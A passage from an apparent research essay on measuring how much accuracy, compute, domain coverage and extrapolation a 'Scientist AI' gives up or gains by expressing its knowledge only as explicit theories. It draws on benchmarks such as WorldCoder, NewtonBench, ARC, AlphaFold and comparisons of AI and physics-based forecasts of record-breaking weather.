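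Neither kind of progress removes a floor. More search brings the system closer to the best theory the format allows, but if that theory leaves out something predictable, the multiplier will eventually grow, as Sutton's argument implies. A looser cap on fitted numbers would lower the floor. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the format loss is in each field, which measurements at several scales and caps would show.

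### Counting training, search and answers separately

So far "compute" has been a single number, but the restricted system uses it for training, search and answering questions. Training builds the system's neural networks. During search, the system proposes theories, fits them to data and discards the bad ones, and it has to repeat some of this work when new data contradict a theory. Answering uses compute every time someone asks a question.

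Two surveys appear to disagree about how much compute theories written as code require because they count different stages. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the compute as substantial, since the system repeatedly writes, revises and queries programs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls one such system efficient, because running a finished Python program doesn't require a language model. A third survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), correctly separates the language model's work of writing the program from the work of running it.

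Davidson and colleagues separated one-time compute from compute per answer for the same reason. Toolformer's extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training, and its answers took no more compute than before. Another method generated 100 solutions to each maths problem and had a second model pick the best. Its compute-equivalent gain was similar to Toolformer's, at more than 26, and its extra training used even less compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much.

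Which cost matters most depends on how often people use the system. Suppose two systems are equally accurate and each took 100 units of compute to train. The restricted system used another 400 units to search for theories, and now needs 0.1 units per million answers. The unrestricted one needs 1 unit per million answers. (These figures are also invented.)

| Answers given | Restricted total | Unrestricted total | Ratio |
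|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 501 | 110 | 4.6 |
| 1 billion | 600 | 1,100 | 0.55 |

The restricted system uses much more compute overall for a small research group, but less for a service that handles a billion queries. A developer who published only the combined ratio would therefore have to say how many answers they assumed when calculating it.

Answering questions by running explicit theories directly can take a lot of compute, especially when the questions are about rare events. To estimate a one-in-a-million chance of harm to within about 10%, the system would have to run the program about 100 million times. An inference machine trained on cases generated by the theories avoids most of that work for each question, but training it takes additional compute.

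### What theories written as code have cost so far

The existing systems closest to a restricted scientist AI are code world models, programs that predict what happens next in a game or simulated environment. A language model usually writes the program, and a separate planner runs it to choose actions.

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) is an early example, built for simple grid worlds such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. GPT-4 writes a Python program, and the software checks whether the program reproduces every move recorded so far. If it doesn't, the software shows GPT-4 some of the failures, and GPT-4 revises the code. Each search stops when a program fits all the data or after 50 revisions.

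An ordinary language-model agent calls the model before every action, so its compute use grows with the length of the task. Once WorldCoder has a working program, it needs at most one call for a new goal. If each puzzle takes 20 actions and a full search for the program takes 50 calls, the ordinary agent's total compute exceeds WorldCoder's during the third puzzle, assuming that every call uses the same compute and the program needs no further repairs.

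These results don't give a compute multiplier. The language-model agent never learned to play Sokoban effectively, so we can't compare the compute needed to reach the same performance. Tang and colleagues also compared WorldCoder with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. That method needed more than a million steps to learn Sokoban with two boxes. But steps measure experience, and a step by a small network uses far less compute than a call to GPT-4.

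WorldCoder's stopping rule would also use a lot of compute in most of science. It assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. When measurements are noisy, the search will either use up its whole budget without finding a program that predicts them exactly, or find one that does so by memorising the noise. *CASSANDRA* (2026), which presents a system for worlds with random events, used WorldCoder as a comparison and had to limit it to the variables that don't involve chance.

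*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) handled randomness and larger worlds by splitting the theory into hundreds of short programs. Each program predicts one aspect of the game, such as what happens when the player touches a skull, and software fits a weight to each. The theory for the video game Montezuma's Revenge was more than 4,000 lines long, while WorldCoder's program for the same game was under 100 lines and wrongly predicted that the player could fly. The longer theory would count more against a cap on fitted numbers, since every program adds a weight.

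PoE-World learned from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 steps of play. On Pong, a simple tennis game, a standard trial-and-error method called PPO needed over a million steps to overtake it, or at least 250 times as much experience. However, PoE-World's level of play was low. It lost by about 12 points in a game to 21, while PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps. On Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World collected the key that scores 100 points, while PPO still had a score of zero after 20 million steps, so no ratio can be calculated for that game.

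The factor of 250 is a sample multiplier, and it favours explicit theories. It leaves out the compute used to write hundreds of programs and to train the language model that wrote them. In a video game, where experience is almost free, that omission could reverse the comparison. It might not in a laboratory, because at $100 per measurement, 4,000 measurements cost $400,000 and a million cost $100 million, and the difference would pay for a lot of program search. A developer should therefore report both the data and the compute each system needs.

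Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested an arrangement similar to the one that Bengio and colleagues propose for the inference machine. They trained a PPO network inside the world model written as programs before letting it play the real game. The network then needed about 200,000 real steps to do better than random play, compared with a million without this training. It also uses less compute per move because it doesn't have to run the programs to plan.

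The choice of score can also change the result. In Montezuma's Revenge, adding rules that exclude physically impossible scenes raised the share of successful plans from 2 in 9 to 5 in 9, but raised the accuracy of next-frame predictions only from 30% to 31%. A multiplier based on prediction error would have shown almost no benefit from those rules.

Board and card games provide the comparisons most favourable to programs. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a language model the rules of a game and records of random play, and had it write a simulator. The software turned the records into tests, and the model revised its code until every test passed or the budget ran out. A planner then used the simulator to look ahead. In 9 of 10 games, this system matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly.

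Some of the compute has moved from the language model to the planner, which plays better the longer it runs if the code is correct. Games with hidden cards need another step because the planner has to estimate what the other players hold. Calculating the exact probabilities of their possible hands can take exponentially long, so the language model also writes a program that generates plausible hands.

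The search itself can be very cheap. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports spending about $2 in total on language-model calls across its experiments. At Connect Four, a written simulator with a planner beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1. Direct play cost $0.001 to $0.005 per game, so even if the whole $2 had been spent writing simulators, it would equal the cost of only 400 to 2,000 games. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) aims to reduce the cost further by having small language models write the code.

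Scientific theories will take more work than these games, because the language model received the games' rules in plain English, and finding the rules is most of the work in science. The game results also don't give a compute multiplier, because they record only who won, and the multiplier requires prediction errors for comparators trained with different amounts of compute. The direct player also had no planner, which may explain much of its disadvantage.

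A developer could get a first estimate with fairly little compute by using a family of language models that differ mainly in size. Each model would predict the outcomes of the same simulated experiments twice, once only through written programs and once with the same software tools but no required format. Plotting log loss against compute, with training, search and answering counted separately, would then give a curve for each system. Simulated experiments make this easier because the tester knows the noise ceiling and can produce as many test questions as estimating the multiplier requires.

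## Measuring which scientific domains the format covers

The accuracy gap and the compute multiplier are averages, so they can hide whole fields in which the restricted system does badly. Domain coverage, the share of problems on which it comes within a stated tolerance of the comparator, makes those fields visible:

coverage = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

For each domain, p is 1 if the restricted system's error is at most the comparator's error plus the tolerance, and 0 otherwise. The weights w sum to 1. The tester must choose the domains, the tolerance and the weights, and each choice can change the result a great deal.

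### Five invented domains

Suppose the questions in the invented example, where the gap is 0.04 nats, come from five domains. Each domain is weighted by its share of the questions, and the tolerance is 0.03 nats.

| Domain (invented) | Weight | Gap (nats) | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | 30% | 0.05 | No |
| Reaction rates | 25% | 0.02 | Yes |
| Crop disease | 20% | 0.09 | No |
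| Strength of alloys | 15% | 0.01 | Yes |
| Orbits | 10% | 0.005 | Yes |

The restricted system passes in three of the five domains, so it covers 60% by count. Those three have weights of 25%, 15% and 10%, so it covers only 50% by weight.

Halving or doubling the tolerance changes both figures, although the two systems give exactly the same answers in every row:

| Tolerance (nats) | Coverage by count (invented) | Coverage by weight (invented) |
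|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.06 | 80% | 80% |

A sensible tolerance is the largest loss of accuracy that wouldn't change what people do with the answer, and the developer should fix it before the test. One figure in nats may not suit every domain. If the comparator beats the naive rule by only 0.02 nats in some field, a system that has learned nothing would pass with a tolerance of 0.03. The developer can avoid this by setting the tolerance at, for example, a tenth of the comparator's improvement over the naive rule.

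Coverage by count is easy to inflate. Splitting "orbits" into planets, moons and comets raises it from three domains out of five (60%) to five out of seven (71%), while coverage by weight stays at 50%. Choosing the weights also takes judgement, since they could follow research spending, the number of questions users ask, or the harm a wrong answer could do. If a developer raised the weight of drug responses to 60% because mistakes there can kill people, and shrank the other weights in proportion, coverage by weight would fall from 50% to 29%.

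Small test sets make the measured gap noisy. If 625 of 2,500 questions are about reaction rates, the invented example's standard deviation of 0.5 nats gives a standard error of 0.02. The true gap of 0.02 is within the tolerance of 0.03, but the measured gap would exceed the tolerance in about three tests out of ten. Calling such a domain undecided is better than forcing a pass or a fail.

### Equation discovery

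The format should do well at equation discovery, where the answer is a formula. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 239 such problems. Of these, 111 are textbook physics equations rearranged to solve for a different variable. The other 128, from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, combine familiar terms with invented ones. For each problem, every system received a table of numbers, a description of the variables and 1,000 language-model calls.

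The best system found the right formula for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. The paper gives a best score of 28.1% for the other group of 128 problems, but this matches the top result on the 25 materials problems alone. Across all 128, the best system in the results table solved about 13.5%. These scores date from the benchmark's launch and come from small language models such as GPT-4o-mini, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

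The measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. On the materials problems, one system found the right formula only 20% of the time, but on 88% of them its predictions were within 10% of the true value at every test point. The second figure is the relevant one for domain coverage, because the comparator only has to predict.

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered 12 known laws of physics, for example by changing an exponent from 2 to 3, so that a language model couldn't recall the answer. They made 108 altered laws and placed each in three settings, from direct measurement of the law to a complex system in which it is one equation among several. The model chooses its own experiments and submits a formula. OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right form in 75.9% of the 324 tasks and in 40.3% of those that combined the hardest laws with the complex systems.

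That score is higher than the best result Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) later reported on NewtonBench, 72.1%, in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. They gave language models a running record of hypotheses, evidence and open questions. The two tests were run separately, and Yu and colleagues used fairly small models, so the largest current ones may well do better.

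The later test is more useful for comparing domains. Here is how one system, built on Gemini-3.7-Flash, did on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the system has to find | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveSciBench-Chem | The rate law of an enzyme reaction | 90.1% |
| NewtonBench | An altered law of physics | 53.0% |
| DiscoverPhysics | The law of motion in a world with unfamiliar physics | 15.2% |

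Part of the drop in the last row comes from a stricter rule. Success on DiscoverPhysics requires both accurate predictions and a good enough explanation (*EvoSCM*, 2026). The figure is also for a single attempt, and it rises to 36.4% with three.

Even physics is too broad to treat as one domain, because a single score would hide large differences between its topics. Averaged over the models that Zheng and colleagues tested, accuracy in the simple setting was 68% for heat transfer and 60% for the speed of sound. In the complex setting, it was 3.3% for heat transfer and 45% for the speed of sound.

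None of these success rates measures coverage, because none of the tests included an unrestricted system that predicted the same outcomes without a formula. The format can express every hidden law in NewtonBench, as with BoxingGym, so a failure there is search loss. A wrong formula can also still predict well. When Zheng and colleagues added a tiny amount of noise to the measurements, GPT-5-mini found the right formula 12–16% less often. As they added more noise, it found the right formula even less often, but its prediction error stayed fairly stable. A tester could turn these benchmarks into coverage tests by training a neural network on the same experiments and comparing its forecasts for new experiments with those of the formulas. Murphy already scores his explicit models on forecasts of this kind.

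### Protein structure

Protein structure is the best-known domain in which learned predictors beat explicit physical models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to predict that shape from the sequence. One line of research tried to do this by modelling the forces between atoms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* gives three reasons why this proved so hard even for moderate-sized proteins: the simulations take too much computation, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and sufficiently accurate models of the physics are difficult to write.

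According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to use evidence from evolution instead by around 2010. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together across related species, even when they are far apart in the chain. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, combined this evidence with known structures and came first by a wide margin in CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind prediction contest. A later review, *Integrating Computational Design and Experimental Approaches for Next-Generation Biologics*, puts AlphaFold2's median score at 92.4 out of 100, close to experimental accuracy.

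The contest's main score has a tolerance built in. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes it as the average share of atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In an invented example, shares of 40, 70, 90 and 100% give a score of 75. A stricter version uses 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If 16% of the atoms are within 0.5 ångströms, the same prediction scores 54. A biologist who only wants the overall fold would reasonably choose the first version, and a chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket would reasonably choose the stricter one.

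By either version, a restricted system that had to rely on physical simulation would currently fail in this domain. That doesn't show that the domain lacks an explicit theory, because much of the trouble is inference loss, as with the short equations of quantum physics. A learned inference machine might help, but producing its synthetic training cases would take the same compute-heavy simulations. Training it on measured structures instead would risk leakage.

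The comparison also favours the network because AlphaFold2 uses related sequences and known structures, while a simulation of forces starts from one sequence. A fair test would allow a written theory to include a rule about amino acids that change together. The domain may also need splitting, because the same review suggests that Rosetta, which combines physics with statistical knowledge, may be more reliable than AlphaFold for flexible loops and moving binding sites.

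### Gene perturbation

Simple methods have done surprisingly well at predicting the effects of gene perturbation, which are the changes in the activity of thousands of genes in a cell when an experimenter turns one or two genes up or down. Several teams have built foundation models for this task, which are neural networks pretrained on data from millions of cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules. Their first dataset covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simplest serious rival was an additive rule:

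activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − activity without either

Gene activity here is on a logarithmic scale. If a gene measures 5 in untreated cells, 6 after A and 5.5 after B (invented figures), the rule adds the two changes and predicts 6.5 after both. The rule uses no data on pairs, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error.

The additive rule by definition can't predict interactions, where two changes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene. None of the deep models found interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change, although this was where they could have improved on the additive rule.

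Another test predicted the effects of perturbing single genes that were not perturbed in the training data. Again, no deep model consistently beat a small linear model, or even the average response to the perturbations in the training data. The most accurate method was a linear model that had learned from perturbations in another cell line. The researchers acknowledge that the test was limited to four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. But they asked the developers of the deep models to check their code, which makes a careless comparison less likely.

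Other groups report similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple baseline beat the leading deep-learning methods, and *Systema* found that plain averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets. The main reply concerns the choice of measure. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* points to newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that the question is still open. Its advice to choose the measure by intended use is sound and applies equally to the tolerance.

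The evidence that explicit theories cover gene perturbation is mixed. The additive rule fits the format well, since it needs no fitted constants beyond the measurements themselves. The linear model fits less well. With ten components and 1,000 measured genes, it has about 11,100 fitted numbers, or 178,000 bits at 16 bits each, which is more than the loosest cap suggested earlier. Neither is a causal graph. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reports that GEARS, the deep model it introduces, beat something close to a causal graph, a method that passed the effects of a perturbation along an inferred network of genes.

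Coverage is relative to a comparator, so a restricted system can pass in a domain because nobody predicts it well. A developer who accepts the format there loses nothing to competitors, but the pass could disappear as soon as someone trains a better network. A coverage table should therefore mark the domains in which the comparator barely beats a simple baseline.

### Writing a program or predicting directly

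The tests so far compare methods that different people built in different ways. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a much more controlled comparison in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They trained one network to write a Python program for the rule, which they call induction, and another to produce the answer grid directly, which they call transduction. Both networks started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and, in the main experiments, learned from the same synthetic puzzles.

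The two networks solved mostly different puzzles, even when the researchers retrained them from different random starting points. Programs were better at counting and combining several ideas, while direct prediction was better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical.

The researchers then scaled up both methods and combined them, using a program if they found one that reproduced all the examples and the direct answer if they didn't. On 400 validation puzzles, each with two tries, the results were:

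| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Programs only | 152 (38%) |
| Direct prediction only | 172 (43%) |
| Combined | 227 (56.75%) |

If the combined system solved only puzzles that at least one of the two methods could solve alone, these totals imply that both methods could solve at most 152 + 172 − 227 = 97 puzzles. At least 55 were then solvable only by writing a program and at least 75 only by direct prediction. The overlap may be larger than in the earlier, smaller runs, but each method still missed a large share of the puzzles the other could solve. The program writer solved about two-thirds as many puzzles as the combined system.

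These scores are now out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the language model of that name scored 97.5% on the original version. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under its standard conditions on the newest version, which is interactive. Neither result compares programs with direct prediction, so the 2024 experiment is still useful for that comparison, although a difference between two small networks might shrink in larger ones. Li and colleagues say that, in theory, the two methods should converge with unlimited training data.

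### Benchmarks with an explicit answer built in

Most of the evidence on equation discovery comes from problems that researchers built from equations. Shojaee and colleagues built the rearranged problems in *LLM-SRBench* from 100 physics equations, keeping only the rearrangements that algebra software could solve and limiting the length of the results. These steps are reasonable for testing whether a system can find a formula, but they guarantee that a short formula exists, so the benchmark can't measure how often one exists in science.

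Harder benchmarks have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues object that a language model may recall the original of a rearranged equation, and that purely synthetic equations have little to do with real phenomena. They address both objections by altering textbook laws, but the altered laws are still formulas. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for testing the recovery of known families of equations, and adds hidden particles and extra dimensions. But its worlds are simulations, so each one already has a program that describes it exactly.

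A hypothetical example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose 30% of the questions scientists care about have a short explicit answer, and the restricted system matches its comparator on 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Its true coverage is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%, but on a benchmark made from known equations, which includes only questions with short explicit answers, the score would be 90%.

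The choice of test cases can also bias the measurement against the format. A tester who took only famous successes of deep learning would underestimate coverage, because researchers build large prediction contests where large datasets exist, and neural networks tend to do best there.

A fairer test uses questions chosen without regard to their answers. For example, a funding agency could list every experiment due to report a numerical result in the next six months, and the tester could draw some at random within each field. Planned experiments are a better source than published papers because journals favour results that fit a tidy explanation. Both systems would receive the same background data for each experiment and forecast the result before its release. The tester would count every question, including those for which the restricted system failed to write a working theory.

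CASP already does part of this. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes how the organisers take structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet published, or are about to solve, and give competitors three weeks to predict them. But they pick targets that will challenge the best systems, so the targets are usually harder than recently solved structures chosen at random. A coverage test should also use results that are unpublished when the predictions are made, but it should choose them at random.

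Random sampling also allows a valid margin of error. If a tester draws 400 questions and the restricted system passes on half of them, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. This calculation requires each question to be scored as a pass or a fail. A single log loss is too noisy to decide which, so each sampled experiment would need enough repeated measurements or related conditions to estimate its own gap.

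### Hybrids

A developer can use different formats for different parts of science. A hybrid uses an explicit theory where one works and an opaque network elsewhere, and it flags every answer that depends on the network. The combined ARC system is a simple hybrid of this type, and it solved 75 more puzzles than programs alone.

A single coverage figure for a hybrid would be misleading. Suppose that in the invented example a network brings drug responses within the tolerance but crop disease still fails. The hybrid then covers 80% by weight, but the developer should report three shares: 50% covered by explicit theories, 30% covered only with an opaque component, and 20% not covered. Naming the domains is as important as giving the shares, because here the opaque component handles drug responses. The safety case for readable theories doesn't extend to those answers, and a guardrail could reasonably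 use a lower threshold for blocking an action when its estimate is flagged as relying on the opaque component.

Some hybrids mix both kinds of component in a single answer, as when a network corrects the forecast of a written equation. Suppose the naive rule has a log loss of 1.00 nats, the equation alone has 0.68 and the corrected forecast has 0.64 (all invented). The equation then accounts for 0.32 of the 0.36 nats of improvement, or 89%. But if the network could reach 0.64 without the equation, all of the improvement could equally be credited to the network. Publishing the error of the equation alone, the network alone and the two together avoids having to divide the credit. Such an answer should carry the flag even if the correction is usually small, unless the network's fitted numbers are within the cap on unexplained parameters.

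The rule for switching between the two parts can also fail. In the ARC experiments, about 9% of the programs that reproduced every example still gave the wrong answer for the new grid. A hybrid with the same rule would present such an answer as explicit and never use the network. A rule that requires an exact fit fails on noisy data, as WorldCoder's would, so the developer has to set a threshold for how close the fit must be, using data separate from the questions that measure coverage.

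Coverage also depends on how much the system searches. Li and colleagues built a version of their system that tried only a few hundred programs per puzzle instead of 20,000. Programs then solved 14% of the validation puzzles and the combined system solved 36.5%, so programs supplied about 38% of its correct answers, compared with 67% in the full version. A developer who reduces search to save money can therefore shift a large share of the answers to the opaque network without changing the format rule. The search budget and the share of users' questions that receive a flagged answer should accompany the coverage figures.

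## Measuring gains outside the training conditions

The gap, the multiplier and the coverage figures mostly describe conditions like those in the training data. A restricted system that does worse in those conditions might still do better in new ones, because a correct mechanism continues to hold there and a pattern fitted to the training data may not. This advantage is called the extrapolation gain, and it can be negative.

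### Why a correct theory should carry over

In the garden, a running sprinkler means no rain, unless somebody has turned it on by hand. In that case the chance of rain stays at 30%. A network trained only on ordinary mornings might still give rain a 1% chance, and its log loss would average 1.39 nats. The causal graph gives 30%, for an average loss of 0.61 nats, so the gain is 0.78 nats.

The arrows have to point the right way, though. A graph with an arrow from sprinkler to rain, instead of from rain to sprinkler, can fit every ordinary morning just as well. But it would imply that turning the sprinkler on keeps the rain away, so its predictions would be as bad as the network's.

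Simple theories also tend to be more accurate beyond the range of the data. The earlier example had ten noisy measurements of a straight-line relation. If the measurements are evenly spaced, then one step past the last one, the fitted line is typically off by about 0.7 times the noise in a single measurement, and the ninth-degree polynomial by about 430 times.

But a wrong theory can do worse than a fitted pattern, because nothing keeps its predictions near the data. In an invented example, a colony of bacteria doubles every hour for the first five hours, in a dish that can hold only 1,000 times the starting number. A theory of constant doubling predicts that after 24 hours the colony will be almost 17 million times its starting size, too high by a factor of nearly 17,000. A network whose predictions level off at the largest colony size in its training data, 32 times the starting size, is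 too low by a factor of only 31.

### Bengio's version of the claim

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI would make better inferences in novel or high-risk situations than a network trained directly on the same amount of real data. They reason that the world model can generate synthetic examples of situations that are rare in the real data for the inference machine to train on. They compare this to AlphaGo, a Go program that became better than any human by training on games generated from the rules.

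Every generated game of Go is valid because the rules are known and never change. A learned theory may be wrong, and synthetic cases generated from a wrong theory would train the inference machine to make the same errors. Bengio and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, warning that a system that commits to one best-fitting model can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They propose spreading belief over many theories instead.

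That remedy may not be enough for the bacteria. A theory in which growth stops at some limit needs at least one more constant than a theory of steady doubling. If that constant takes 16 bits to state, it cuts the theory's weight by a factor of 65,536, and the first five hours of data don't restore any of that weight. The system would need evidence from other colonies, or from biology in general, to give the theory with a limit substantial weight.

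Limited computing power could also make extrapolation worse. Bengio and colleagues expect a real system to tend to use approximate theories that reduce the compute needed for inference, and they note that such theories may be valid only in specific domains. A system could therefore rely on theories that work well in familiar conditions but fail outside them.

### Designing the test

To measure the gain, the tester has to hold out whole blocks of conditions:

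| What to hold out | Possible training data | Possible test data |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | Crop trials in Europe | Crop trials in East Africa |
| Periods | Results up to 2020 | Results from 2024 onwards |
| Populations | Drug responses in adults | Drug responses in children |
| Interventions | Cells with one gene switched off | Cells with two genes switched off |

The tester should choose the blocks before anyone trains either system. Even if the two systems are equally good everywhere, each will score higher in about half of the blocks by chance, so someone who chooses blocks afterwards can show a gain for either system. Like ordinary test questions, the blocks must also be new to any language model that proposes theories.

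The number of blocks usually matters more than the number of questions. Suppose the tester holds out 10 hospitals and finds an average gain of 0.30 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.30 nats between hospitals. The standard error is then about 0.09 nats, and asking more questions at the same hospitals will barely reduce it.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, express this uncertainty as an interval that covers the error in a new domain with a chosen probability, provided that all the domains are independent draws from the same population. In a simplified version, a tester measures errors in 19 domains and then adds another. Each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new domain has a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst. This reasoning fails if the new domain is of a different type, such as a children's hospital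 after 19 hospitals for adults.

A single average also hides how the gain changes with distance from the training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, use a measure that other fields could copy. They express how far a weather record exceeds the old one in units of local variability:

depth = (new value − old record) / standard deviation of the yearly extremes

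If the July record somewhere is 38°C and the hottest July reading varies by 1.5 degrees from year to year, a reading of 41°C has a depth of 2, because it is 3 degrees above the record and 3 divided by 1.5 is 2. A chemist could likewise measure how much heavier a test molecule is than the heaviest one in the training data. Plotting both systems' errors against this kind of distance would show whether the gain grows with distance and where the theory stops working.

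### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides the largest test of this kind. The explicit theory is a physics-based model that uses equations of atmospheric motion people wrote down long ago. Neural networks trained on decades of past weather now beat it on most average scores. Record-breaking weather lies outside the range of the local training data, so it tests whether the networks can extrapolate.

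In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They released a first version in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They defined the records for each place and month as the most extreme values from 1979 to 2017, then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke them. In 2020 they found 162,751 new heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

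The networks generally had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times (the time between the forecast and the weather it predicts). The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the local maximum in the training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation and expected newer networks that forecast probabilities to have similar difficulties.

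Much of the later debate is about the decision to score forecasts only on days when a record occurred, which selects cases by their outcome. Networks like these learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature on a certain day is normally distributed with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the record is 40°C (invented figures). An ideal forecast of the average is 38°C. On days that break the record, the temperature averages 41.1°C, so this forecast is 3.1 degrees too low on average. On days that break it by at least 2 degrees, the forecast is 4.7 degrees too low on average. The error grows with the margin even though the forecast is based on the true distribution.

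HRES forecasts one physically possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it reaches extreme values more often. It also predicts some records that never happen, and a test restricted to actual records doesn't count those false alarms. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also compared GraphCast and HRES on cases in which both forecasts exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better.

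Zhang later joined Biegert and colleagues in reanalysing the same 2022 forecasts from HRES and three networks, using several scores (*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, 2026). HRES tended to win when they scored only observed extremes, while the networks generally won on scores that covered all days but gave extremes more weight. The networks missed more records, and HRES raised more false alarms. One of the weighted scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, so it may favour cautious forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts before scoring them, and also found that the networks mostly had more potential to predict extremes.

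**Forecasts of probabilities.** Results for heat contradict the expectation about newer networks. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI systems with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points, using weather over land in 2022. One AI system, WeatherNext 2, had a squared error 24% lower than the physics ensemble's when forecasting the probability of record heat three days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

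Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the same physics ensemble and found that the AI advantage for heat grew with depth. Two days ahead, the AI systems' scores were 18–34% better at the old record and 55–62% better at a depth of 2. Only 28 heat cases reached that depth, so the second range is uncertain. At the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases where no record occurred. On the 28 deepest cases, its forecasts were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's, although that figure has the same selection problem as before. For wind, two of the AI systems lost their advantage at a depth of 2 when forecasting ten days ahead, and a third did worse than the physics ensemble throughout.

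Results also depend on what the tester counts as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of 2022. One contains 622,799 heat records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. WeatherNext 2 clearly won on one reconstruction and had mixed results on the other. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a better test because neither AI system trained directly on them. Against those measurements, WeatherNext 2's squared error on records was 10% lower than the physics ensemble's for forecasts three days ahead and 19% lower for forecasts three and a half days ahead.

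Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than data-driven models. Their formal review excluded preprints, so it does not cover the October studies by Wessel and Van Velthoven.

A Scientist AI would answer in probabilities, so the comparisons between ensembles are the most relevant. They suggest that the explicit theory currently has a negative extrapolation gain for heat, at least in 2022, the only year both teams tested. The evidence for wind is mixed. These results don't prove that networks can extrapolate to weather unlike any in their training data, because a record in one place may resemble ordinary weather elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented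 rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because the rain resembled earlier extremes in other regions.

### Gambles, orbits and dark matter

The best support for a positive gain comes from economics. Andrews and colleagues used standard economic models and black-box algorithms to predict how much money people would accept in place of a gamble. The black boxes predicted better when the training and test data came from the same domain, such as one group of participants, but the economic models carried over better to new domains. This pattern would justify the explicit-theory format despite its lower accuracy within the training domain. However, people developed these economic models over decades of research on how people choose, and a scientist AI that had to find its own theory might find one that carried over less well.

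A network can predict planetary orbits well without learning the mechanism behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on orbits and then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. The training data ran to 20 billion tokens, according to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on why the network didn't learn the mechanism. The network predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but when Vafa and colleagues used it to predict forces, the results didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. They ran formula-search software on the predicted forces, and it returned a nonsensical law.

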